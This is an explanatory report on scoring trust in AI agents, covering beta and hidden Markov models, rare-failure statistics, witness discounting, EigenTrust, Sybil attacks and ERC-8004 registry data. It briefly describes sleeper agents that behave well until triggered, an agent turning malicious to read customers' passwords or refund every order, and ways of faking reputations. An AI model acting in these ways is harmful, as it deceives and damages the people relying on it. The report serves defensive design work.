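Forgetting is most useful after a lasting change. Suppose the refund agent has been right 95% of the time over 1,000 refunds, and a faulty update then reduces its accuracy to 50%. Without forgetting, its score is 0.949 at the time of the update and takes about 1,250 more refunds to fall below 0.7. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the score is 0.909 at the update and falls below 0.7 after about 14 refunds.

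The same responsiveness makes the score overreact to chance. ElSalamouny and colleagues compare two scores for an agent with five successes followed by one failure. The plain beta score falls from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the score falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so success and failure are rated about equally likely on the next attempt, although the agent succeeded in five of six.

To find out when forgetting makes a beta score more accurate, they derived a formula for the score's average error, where the error is the squared difference between the score and the agent's true chance of success on the next task. They applied it to an imaginary agent with four internal states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. After each task, the agent stays in its current state with a fixed probability, which they call its stability. Otherwise, it moves to one of the other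 three at random.

| Stability | What happens | Best forgetting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The agent has usually changed state by the next task, so recent outcomes are a poor guide to it | Close to 1, which gives the long-run average |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | The agent stays in a state long enough for recent outcomes to be informative | Below 1, at a value that depends on the stability |
| Exactly 1 | The agent never changes | Close to 1, because every outcome is relevant |

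Forgetting therefore suits an agent that changes occasionally and stays the same for a while in between. If an agent changes with almost every task, its last few outcomes are little help in predicting the next, so the long-run average is the best available guess.

The analysis is less helpful for choosing the factor, which strongly affects the error for agents with a stability above 0.9. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite an earlier rule, 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of outcomes over which the agent's behaviour stays the same, but point out that it comes with no method for estimating *m*. The shop would have to know how often its agent's behaviour changes, which is part of what it wants to learn from the score.

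Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by letting the program adjust how fast it forgets. The program uses its old record to predict each new batch of outcomes. It relies more on that record when the prediction is good and forgets it faster when the prediction is poor. The researchers tested the method on the customer ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. Its average prediction error was 0.34. The best fixed factor, 0.82, gave an error of 0.35, but they could identify that factor only by trying every factor on the same ratings. The gain in accuracy is tiny and the sample is small, though the method has the practical advantage that nobody has to guess the factor in advance.

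### Agents that switch between states

Some agents switch between a few distinct ways of behaving. The refund agent might work well when the order database is up to date and badly when it is not. A hidden Markov model describes such an agent with a set of states, a success rate for each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The states are hidden because the shop sees only the outcomes and has to infer the current state from them.

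ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example of an agent with two states. In the good state, the agent succeeds 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of leaving that state after each task. In the bad state, it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 25% chance of leaving. A good spell therefore lasts 100 tasks on average, and a bad spell lasts four. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a prediction for the next task, shown here beside a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.95.

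| What the shop has just seen | Hidden Markov prediction | Beta score with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of correct refunds | 94% | 95% |
| Then one wrong refund | 83% | 91% |
| Then a second wrong refund | 44% | 87% |
| Then a correct refund | 90% | 87% |

One wrong refund could easily be an ordinary mistake in the good state. Two in a row are much more likely in the bad state, so the prediction falls sharply. Correct refunds are rare in the bad state, so the prediction recovers almost at once after a single one. The beta score falls by about the same amount for each failure, so a cluster of mistakes lowers it about as much as the same number spread over a month.

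In practice the shop doesn't know the success rates or the chances of switching, and must estimate them from the record. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, use a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the estimates to make the observed sequence of outcomes more probable. The algorithm can stop at estimates that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall.

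A test compared the hidden Markov model with the beta model on a simulated agent with the same four states as in the earlier analysis. The hidden Markov model was limited to two states so that it could not copy the agent exactly, and both methods were given 300 outcomes. The hidden Markov model predicted better when the agent changed state often. For more stable agents, a beta score with a well-chosen forgetting factor was slightly better, but the hidden Markov model beat beta scores with most other factors.

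Parhizkar and colleagues later tested the same hidden Markov method and found no such advantage. In their simulations, a program repeatedly chose among ten agents, some of which changed over time. They ran 20 cases, varying how the agents changed and how many did, and measured how often the chosen agent failed. The hidden Markov model usually did worse than a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.8, except when the agents switched at random between good and bad.

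The two tests differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. ElSalamouny and colleagues had 300 outcomes from one agent. Parhizkar and colleagues started with 100 outcomes spread over ten agents, and about ten per agent is very few for a model with so many numbers to estimate. They also measured choices among agents instead of the accuracy of one prediction. A company with a single agent and a long record is closer to the earlier test, while one that picks among many little-known agents is closer to the later test.

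Parhizkar and colleagues got their best results by adding an alarm to the plain beta model. The alarm uses the Page-Hinkley test, which scores each outcome 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After each outcome, the test subtracts the agent's average so far from the score, adds an allowance of 0.05, and adds the result to a running total. For an agent that has been right 95% of the time, a correct refund adds 0.10 to the total and a wrong one subtracts 0.90. The alarm goes off when the total has fallen more than 12 below its highest point, which would take about 30 refunds if the agent's success rate dropped to 50%.

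When the alarm goes off, the program stops using that agent. This method had significantly fewer failures than the hidden Markov model in 10 of the 20 cases and tied in the other 10. It beat the beta score with forgetting in 13 cases, tied in 6 and lost in 1. It lost when most of the agents turned bad for a while and then became good again, because the program had already dropped them. An organization with only one agent cannot switch to another, but it could use the same alarm to demote the agent and look for the cause.

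*Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* infers an agent's state from the circumstances of each interaction as well as its outcome. If the refund agent fails mainly on orders from abroad, a model that records the country can predict the next failure, while a model that records only successes and failures can't register it until it has happened.

### Step rules that cut trust quickly

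Many systems use a simpler step rule like *AGENTCAP*'s, which stores only the current score and raises it by a small fraction of its distance from 1 or lowers it by a larger fraction of its distance from 0. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which models trust between parties that both cooperate and compete, suggests fractions of about 0.10 for gains and 0.30 for losses. It bases the difference on behavioural research into negativity bias, people's tendency to react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

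*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in such settings, shows the effect of this kind of rule. Trust takes about 60 steps of steady cooperation to rise from 0.2 to nearly 1, but about 15 steps of steady defection to fall from 1 to nearly 0. After a lapse in an otherwise cooperative run, trust loses in 5 steps what it gained in 25.

A step rule is closely related to the beta model. If gains and losses both use a fraction of 0.05, the new score is 95% of the old score plus 5% of the latest outcome, counted as 1 or 0. This gives outcomes the same weights as a forgetting factor of 0.95, but without the two imaginary outcomes that keep the beta score below 0.955. However, a step rule doesn't track how much evidence is behind a score, so it provides no measure of certainty and can't distinguish a 0.9 based on ten outcomes from a 0.9 based on ten thousand.

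When the gain and loss fractions differ, the score is no longer an estimate of the agent's success rate. For an agent with a fixed success rate *p*, the score settles on average at *p*/(*p* + ω(1 − *p*)), where ω is the loss fraction divided by the gain fraction. With a gain fraction of 0.10 and a loss fraction of 0.30, ω is 3, and an agent that is right 90% of the time averages only 0.75. Nipu and colleagues prove the same result for their version of the beta model, which uses forgetting and counts each failure ω times. At ω = 3, an agent that is right 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. They treat the low scores as a safety margin, because when reliability collapses, trust falls even more sharply.

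In the long run, however, the shop could get the same margin by raising its threshold. With ω = 3, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a success rate of 98.3%, so a shop that reads the score as a probability will be much stricter than it intended. To require a 95% success rate, it should set the threshold at 0.86.

The heavier penalty makes scores fall faster than they recover. Under the 0.10 and 0.30 rule, one failure takes a score of 0.95 down to 0.665, and the agent needs 19 good outcomes in a row to get back. The failure cuts the score by 30% whether it follows 8 good outcomes or 8,000. In the plain beta model, one failure after 8 successes lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.82, but one failure after 8,000 lowers it by only about 0.0001.

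How sharply a failure should lower an agent's trust score depends on what the failure indicates. The beta model treats a failure as an ordinary error by an agent whose success rate is fixed, so a long good record should outweigh it. A fast cut makes sense if the failure suggests that the agent has changed or that somebody has taken control of it, because the old record then no longer applies. Sleeper agents, for example, behave well until something triggers them. To defend groups of agents against them, *DynaTrust* (2026) combines a beta distribution with a rule under which one clear malicious action can destroy trust in an agent.

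The shop could reserve the fast cut in trust for actions like trying to read customers' passwords, which is far stronger evidence that an agent has changed than misjudging a damaged parcel. If the shop applies one rule to both, it will either punish ordinary mistakes too harshly or react too slowly to an attack.

### Rare disasters

All these methods rely on failures that occur often enough to appear in the record, but the worst failures may be much rarer. Suppose 5% of an agent's refunds are faulty and each faulty refund costs the shop $40, while once in 10,000 refunds the agent does something that costs $50,000, such as refunding every order in the database. The ordinary mistakes cost an average of $2 per refund, and the rare disaster costs an average of $5. Yet the first 1,000 refunds have a 90% chance of including no such disaster.

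If an agent's true failure rate is *e*, the probability that it completes *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *e*)^*N*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *e*, the shop needs enough clean trials that an agent with a rate of *e* or higher would have at most a 5% chance of producing the same record. Solving (1 − *e*)^*N* = 0.05 gives the required number of trials, *N* ≈ 3/*e*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

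| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

At 200 refunds a day, the shop would need 150 days to complete the trials in the last row, with somebody checking every refund. The beta model gives almost the same answer, because its starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely saves only one trial.

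Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this calculation to decide when an agent may stop asking for approval. Their software checks each command just before the agent runs it and keeps a separate record for each type of action on each resource. They criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because its failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. They calculate that meeting an operator's own stated risk tolerance would take 3 to 15 times as much evidence.

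*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of trained control programs, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Each observed failure increases the number of episodes needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail and about 47,000 if one does.

A forgetting factor of 0.95 makes such targets unreachable, because the record never counts for more than 20 outcomes, and 20 clean trials can only rule out failure rates above about 14%. Retaining the equivalent of 30,000 outcomes would require a factor of about 0.99997, and the score would then respond very slowly to changes in the agent. The shop can avoid this conflict by keeping two records, one that discounts old outcomes quickly to detect changes and one that counts all outcomes equally to support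 claims about rare failures.

Even 30,000 clean trials are enough only if the trials are independent and the agent stays the same. If 25,000 of the refunds were for nearly identical orders, they are weak evidence of how the agent handles an unusual one. If the supplier replaces the underlying model after 20,000 refunds, only the last 10,000 are trials of the current agent. And if the disaster happens only when a customer's message contains a particular trick, the record is evidence about that risk only if customers have tried the trick. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how clean test records can put limits on what an agent is likely to achieve, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing them can change the guarantee substantially.

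For the most damaging actions, waiting for a long enough record is therefore impractical. Taneja and Weber sort actions into 33 classes by severity, and an agent always needs approval for actions in the 13 most severe classes, however clean its record. The shop's $500 ceiling also applies whatever the agent's record, but it limits only the size of each refund. An agent could refund every order in the database while staying under $500 each time, so the shop would also need a daily limit on the agent's total refunds.

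## Using reports from other agents

A shop that has just installed the refund agent has almost no record to compute a score from. Other shops may have used the same agent for months, so it makes sense to ask them. The beta model combines their experience with the shop's own by simple addition. If the shop has seen 2 correct refunds and no wrong ones, the agent's score is 0.75. If another shop reports 88 correct refunds and 8 wrong ones, the totals are 90 and 8, and the score rises to 0.91.

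A party that supplies such a report, called a witness, should give both counts and not just a success rate, so that the shop knows how much evidence there is. Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, recommends that reports contain everything relevant to the estimate as concisely as possible. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, the two counts are enough because the beta model uses nothing else.

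Adding the counts gives the right answer only if the agent behaves the same way towards both shops and the witness tells the truth. In one of Teacy's examples, two customers of a video service see different quality because their networks differ, but both notice when the service's computers keep going offline. An honest report can therefore be misleading in some respects but still useful. A dishonest witness may invent failures to harm a competitor (false blame) or successes to help a partner (false praise).

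Teacy considers exaggerated counts perhaps the most damaging kind of lie, because they give the liar more influence over the result. Suppose the shop has seen an agent handle 5 of 10 refunds correctly, for a score of 0.5. A partner of the agent's supplier then claims to have seen it handle 100 refunds, all correctly. If the shop adds these to its own record, the score rises to 0.95.

### Discounting a report by the witness's reputation

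Jøsang and Ismail proposed giving a report less weight when the witness has a weaker reputation. Their rule first turns a record of *r* good and *s* bad outcomes into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose the shop's belief in the witness is *B*, and the witness's report about the agent translates into *b*, *d* and *u*. The shop then adopts these values:

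*b*′ = *Bb*, *d*′ = *Bd*, *u*′ = 1 − *b*′ − *d*′

The shop accepts the report only as far as it believes the witness and treats the rest as uncertainty. Praise from a distrusted witness therefore has little effect, but it does not count against the agent. The trust score is *b*′ + *u*′/2.

For example, a witness with a record of 8 good outcomes and no bad ones reports that the agent got 7 refunds right and 1 wrong. The shop's belief in the witness is 8/10, or 0.8. The report gives a belief of 0.7 in the agent, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Discounting changes these to 0.56, 0.08 and 0.36, so the agent's score is 0.74. Without discounting, it would have been 0.80. In terms of counts, the eight reported refunds now count as about 3.6.

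| Witness's own record | What one reported success counts for |
|---|---|
| No record | 0 |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 0.29 |
| 3 good, 0 bad | 0.50 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.63 |
| 1,000 good, 0 bad | 0.997 |

The rule has a loophole because it discounts one large report more heavily than many small ones. Suppose the partner who invented 100 successes has a record of 8 good outcomes. If the partner sends the invented successes in one report, they count as 7.3 successes, and the agent's score rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If the partner sends them in 100 separate reports, each counts as 0.73, and the score rises to 0.93. An example in Jøsang and Ismail's paper discounts each piece of feedback separately, which leaves the loophole open.

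Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, trace the inconsistency to combining reports by adding evidence but discounting them by multiplying probabilities. They replace the discounting rule with one that multiplies the evidence itself. If the shop decides that a witness's reports are worth 70%, then 100 reported successes count as 70, whether the witness sends them in one report or several. The new rule is consistent, but it removes the old rule's limit on the effect of a single large lie.

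Another difficulty is choosing which reputation to use when weighing a report. Jøsang and Ismail imagine a rating centre that discounts each trader's feedback by that trader's reputation, which comes from trading. But a good trader can report carelessly, and a fraudster can gain credibility as a reporter by trading honestly for a while. In later lecture notes, *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), Jøsang separates functional trust, which concerns how well someone does a job, from referral trust, which concerns how well they recommend others for it. The rating centre would need to discount feedback by referral trust.

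### Testing a witness against later outcomes

TRAVOS, the model in Teacy's thesis, estimates referral trust directly. Each time the shop receives a report about an agent and then uses that agent, the program compares the report with what happened. If a witness's past reports have matched the outcomes poorly, its next report affects the score less.

Suppose a witness has recommended ten agents to the shop and claimed that each was right about 90% of the time. The shop used all ten, and together they were right 60% of the time. The shop now has good reason to give the witness's next claim of 90% much less weight, whether the witness lied or had easier orders.

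In Teacy's simulations, TRAVOS outperformed the beta reputation system, the most similar model at the time. The simulated trustors had the chance to learn which witnesses were accurate, but a real shop often asks for reports because it is new and has few later outcomes to compare them with. The thesis also leaves changes in agents' behaviour to future work. If an agent gets worse after an honest witness has praised it, comparing the report with later outcomes will make the witness look unreliable.

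A shop that believes false praise about an agent will discover the truth by using it. False blame is harder to detect, because the shop will probably avoid the agent and so never see the good work that would disprove the report. To check, the shop could occasionally give a criticised agent a small, safe task.

### Discounting a report for what it contains

Some systems judge a report by its content and ignore it if it disagrees with most other reports or with the trustor's own experience. *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* (Muller, Liu and Zhang, 2015) proves that discounting a report because of such disagreement is a mistake if the witnesses act independently, even when the report looks like a lie because it is the only warning about a well-regarded agent.

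A report that conflicts with a shop's opinion of an agent can still be useful evidence, even from an unreliable witness. Suppose the shop is 90% sure that an agent is sound. A witness tells the truth half the time and otherwise says "sound" or "faulty" with equal probability. If the witness says "faulty", there is an 83% chance that it was answering at random, but the shop should still become less confident. A faulty agent would get this warning 75% of the time and a sound one 25% of the time, so Bayes' rule lowers the shop's confidence from 90% to 75%. A second independent warning from an equally reliable witness lowers it to 50%, and a third to 25%. A shop that discarded every report that conflicted with its opinion would stay at 90% however many warnings it received.

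The general proof treats an opinion as a probability distribution over the ways an agent might behave. If the shop has only one report, it cannot discount that report for disagreeing with others. If independent witnesses send several reports, the shop can form an opinion from each one alone and multiply these opinions together, with a correction so that the shop's starting belief counts only once. This gives the correct answer without checking whether the reports agree. Each opinion already accounts for the chance that the witness is lying, so discounting reports further for disagreement counts the same suspicion twice.

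Muller and colleagues also simulated the effect of wrongly rejecting reports. A user who filtered reports by content rejected accurate ones in 15% to 20% of cases and earned less than a user who kept them all, but still did much better than one who ignored reports altogether. The filter's decisions also depended on the order of the evidence. In one run, it rejected a favourable report about an agent because two unfavourable ones had arrived first. When the user started with more favourable evidence, the filter accepted the favourable report and rejected the other two.

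The full result does not hold when witnesses collude. If one person controls all three witnesses in the example above, their warnings should count as one, and confidence should rise no further than 75%. But part of the proof still holds, and it is still a mistake to dismiss reports because they contradict the shop's own observations. Comparing reports with one another might help against colluders, although a simple filter that favours the majority will favour the largest group of liars. Muller and colleagues recommend using clustering methods to look for such groups.

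The criticism applies when a program lowers a report's weight because of what that report claims. The critics say TRAVOS and a later filter for the beta system make this mistake. The criticism does not apply to learning from a witness's past accuracy, which is evidence about the witness.

### EigenTrust

The shop can use past accuracy to judge only witnesses it already knows. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, introduces an algorithm that extends trust to strangers and gives every participant a single network-wide score. Its designers wanted to help users of file-sharing networks avoid people who uploaded fake files. The algorithm has four steps.

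1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
2. It divides the results by their total, so that the trust it places in others adds up to 1. No agent can gain influence by handing out extreme ratings.
3. Each agent starts with a share of the network's trust and passes it on to others in these proportions. The program repeats this until the shares settle.
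4. In every round, a fixed fraction *a* of all trust goes to a few agents that the designers trusted in advance.

Agent *i*'s share in the next round is (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *ap*ᵢ. *t*ⱼ is agent *j*'s current share, *c*ⱼᵢ is the proportion of it that *j* passes to *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the proportion of the advance trust that goes to *i*.

The fourth step stops groups of colluders. In a network of four agents, for example, Ann's agent is trusted in advance and trusts only Ben's. Ben's agent places 90% of its trust in Ann's and 10% in a fraudster's agent that once helped it. The fraudster's agent and an accomplice place all their trust in each other.

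| Fraction *a* returned in each round | Ann's agent | Ben's agent | The two colluders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 38% | 15% |

Without the fourth step, a little trust passes to the colluders in every round and stays with them, so they end up with all of it. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, the trust scores in a network of 1,000 participants settled in fewer than ten rounds. The algorithm greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the participants belonged to a malicious group.

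The method therefore depends on choosing the right agents to trust in advance. Kamvar and colleagues suggest the network's designers and first users, who have little reason to destroy what they built, and warn against including any member of a malicious group. A company could choose agents it has tested itself. In an open market, whoever chooses the agents has a great deal of power over everyone else's score.

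EigenTrust's scores alone are also unsuitable for setting an autonomy level. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average among 1,000 agents is 0.001. They rank the agents, but two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre. The first step of the calculation also gives a zero both to an agent that performed badly and to one that nobody has tried. The shop could use EigenTrust to choose between two refund agents, but not to decide whether the chosen agent should be allowed to pay out $500.

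### Collusion and Sybil attacks

Colluders can make their reputations look real by mixing false praise with honest work. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men nearly sold a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities, so it can collude without partners. Each kind of attack needs its own defence.

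| Attack | Defence | Where the defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | Compare the witness's earlier reports with later outcomes | The witness can be accurate about every agent except its partner's |
| False blame | Accept complaints only from parties that can prove a transaction | A competitor can make a small purchase in order to complain |
| Exaggerated counts | Limit how much one witness's reports can count in total | The witness can report under several names |
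| Collusion | Return some trust to agents trusted in advance, or search the ratings for groups | Colluders can do enough good work to attract trust from outside |
| Sybil attack | Ignore witnesses with no record, or charge for each report | False identities can give one another a record, and a charge also deters honest witnesses |

EigenTrust offers some protection against Sybil attacks because new identities start with no trust. If the accomplice in the example split into a hundred false identities, the colluders' total share would still be 15% at *a* = 0.2. They could raise it only by persuading Ben's agent, or someone else outside the group, to trust them more. A simple average of ratings has no such limit, since every new identity adds another vote.

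### Delegation chains

Reports and work often pass through several agents. Trust can pass along such a chain only if every link concerns the same kind of task. The last link must be trust in someone's ability to do the task, and every earlier link must be trust in someone's recommendations. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either task.

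A report should also count for less with each agent it passes through. In the earlier example, a report of 7 correct refunds and 1 wrong one gave a score of 0.80 before any discount and 0.74 after one. If the report comes through a second witness whom the first one believes to the same extent, the score falls to 0.69, and the eight refunds count for about 2.1 refunds. In a long enough chain, the score approaches 0.5, which is the score with no reports at all.

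Jøsang recommends passing on the original report unaltered instead of a conclusion based on it. Otherwise, if two witnesses both base their opinions on what a third shop told them, the shop receiving those opinions may count one experience as two.

When one agent delegates work to another, the shop also has to consider how well the first checks the second's work. Suppose the fraud checker hires another agent to read photographs of damaged goods, and that agent misjudges 10% of them. If the fraud checker catches 80% of these mistakes, 2% of the photographs reach the shop with a wrong judgement. If it catches only 20%, 8% do. The fraud checker's record on its own part of the work doesn't show how many of the other agent's mistakes it catches.

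The shop therefore needs evidence of how well the fraud checker can check the photograph reader. A third party could certify this, as in the signed-report scheme of Tomašev and colleagues. The shop could also submit photographs whose right answers it already knows and count how many mistakes the fraud checker fails to correct.

This kind of evidence stays useful when the chain of agents changes. If the fraud checker switches to a cheaper reader that misjudges 20% of the pictures, and the checker still catches 80% of those mistakes, 4% of the judgements the shop receives will be wrong. The estimate no longer holds if the new reader makes mistakes that the fraud checker cannot recognise, such as accepting convincing AI-generated photographs of damage.

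### Public registries and their data

Public registries now collect reports about AI agents on a large scale. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines an identity registry that gives each agent a permanent number, a reputation registry where others can rate the agent, and a validation registry for independent checks of its work.

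In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
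| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a second account. The registry also doesn't require evidence that a reviewer has used the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that most purchases of an agent's services would involve.

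To find likely Sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests Sybils but doesn't prove them, since one company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. Large groups of these reviewers also moved through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels, which looks more like an automated program than like customers. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

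Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, ratings flagged as suspicious raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. When agents were registered on more than one blockchain, their scores on different chains were not significantly correlated. If the scores measured how good an agent was, they should agree at least roughly.

Ratings were similarly concentrated in an earlier dataset. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. They had received 980 ratings from 197 accounts, and one account had submitted 645 of those. Liu does not call this malicious. Many of the ratings record whether an agent was online, and an automated monitoring service could honestly produce many such ratings.

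The numbers are hard to interpret. Reviewers can enter almost any value and choose their own labels, so the same field contains ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenues in dollars. A 4 labeled "review" could be excellent or terrible. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so a single extreme value can outweigh everything else. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

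Restricting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still raise an average by adding perfect ratings. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *τ* would take *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) of them. An agent with 10 ratings that average 80 would need 10 more to reach 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. For the typical agent, one is enough. Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to control about half of the ratings, but rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings each on average, so five false ratings would outnumber them and cost less than two cents.

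The standard's designers did not intend the raw average as a trust score. The specification warns that averaging over all reviewers invites Sybil attacks, and it leaves filtering and scoring to other services. One of these, Helixa, does not use the average and computes its own score for agents on Base. Another Ethereum standard, ERC-8126, combines several layers of verification with a risk score from 0 to 100. Most of this work is at an early stage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, of which only two are final.

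The money at stake is still small. In Xiong and colleagues' payment data for Base, the median agent had received $0.70. But that is about 259 times the cost of a rating, and the incentive to cheat will grow if agents start to handle larger sums. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone had lost money because of a false reputation.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them. They also want every rating to refer to a real payment or a verified task. An owner could still pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, minus a small fee. Proof of payment therefore needs to be combined with their proposed limit on the total influence of accounts that share a source of money.

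## New agents, changed agents and unfamiliar tasks

A trust score summarises an agent's past work, so it is little help when the agent is new. It can also mislead when the agent has changed its name, its software or its job since the shop collected the evidence.

### Starting scores and trial periods

Every new agent needs a score before its first task. The beta model starts it at 0.5, *AGENTCAP* starts it at 0.8, and Sharma and colleagues give each new network tool the full 100 points. A high starting score can make sense for a company that tests an agent before installing it, but not for a market that admits any agent.

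The designer has to choose the starting score and how much evidence that score counts as. In the beta model, the numbers of imaginary successes and failures determine both.

| Start | Imaginary successes and failures | Starting score | Correct refunds in a row to reach 0.85 | Wrong refunds in a row to fall below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 5 | Starts below |
| Low | 1 and 4 | 0.20 | 22 | Starts below |
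| Borrowed, counted lightly | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Borrowed, counted heavily | 18 and 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 6 |

A new agent can borrow a score from agents that resemble it. Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman argue in *Stage* (2014) that malicious agents may share patterns in their descriptions or social networks. Their program looks for patterns that distinguish trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones, then uses them to estimate how trustworthy a newcomer is. In their tests, this worked significantly better than well-known trust models when such patterns existed, and at least as well when they didn't.

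The patterns have to be hard to fake. A supplier can easily reword an agent's description, but can't as easily hide which company built it. An honest newcomer that resembles bad agents also starts with a low score, so the agent's own record should quickly replace the borrowed score. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, by Sreenivas and Cohen, simulated online markets and found that the agents that did best relied mainly on their memory of past dealings and used stereotypes only as a last resort.

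A newcomer can also bring references. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier trust model, FIRE, in which an agent presents ratings that others have given it. FIRE also uses rules about roles, such as expecting agents from the same organisation to treat one another well. References are useful if the shop can verify who wrote them, but an agent that chooses its own references will leave out the bad ones.

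A trial period produces new evidence about the agent itself. The refund agent's time at level 1 is a trial, because an employee approves every payment. The best trial tasks are easy to check and easy to undo. Tomašev and colleagues include both properties in their classification of tasks, and they count drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. A new agent could therefore draft replies to customers from its first day while an employee sends them.

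### Agents that get no work

If only agents with good scores get work, an agent with a bad score has no way to improve it. Suppose the shop has two refund agents and sends each claim to the one with the higher score. One of them gets its first refund wrong, and its beta score falls to 0.33. As long as the other agent's score stays above that, the first gets no more claims and stays at 0.33, even if it would have been right 99% of the time.

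Permissions can create the same trap. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent that isn't allowed to run tests can't build up a record of passing them.

Some systems let a bad score recover with time. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an idle agent's score drifts back towards 0.5, so an agent whose only answer was wrong rises from 0 to 0.25 after 30 days. Waiting can't raise the score above 0.5, so it helps only if a neutral score is enough to get some work. The score of an agent that was wrong hundreds of times recovers just as quickly.

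A better solution is to keep collecting evidence while the agent has no authority. At level 0, the refund agent still drafts refunds and an employee still corrects them, so its record keeps growing. The shop could also have it draft decisions on claims that another agent is handling, and compare the two agents' decisions.

Language models seem to regain some trust in an agent that fails early if they keep working with it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often six models checked on a partner over a series of games. The four most capable checked a consistently reliable partner about 60–85% less than one with no history. Claude Opus, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. If the partner failed in the first game, the models kept checking it more often, though less so in later games.

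### Agents that take a new name

Any agent that can change its name can get the starting score again, which is called whitewashing. This benefits an agent whenever its current score is below the starting score. Under *AGENTCAP*, where an agent recovers slowly from an anomaly, a new name would restore the starting score at once. A company can prevent this by assigning its agents' names itself, but a public registry can't if it lets owners create new accounts.

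In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much harm it does when people can get new names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

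When names are permanent, players can easily maintain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back looking like a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

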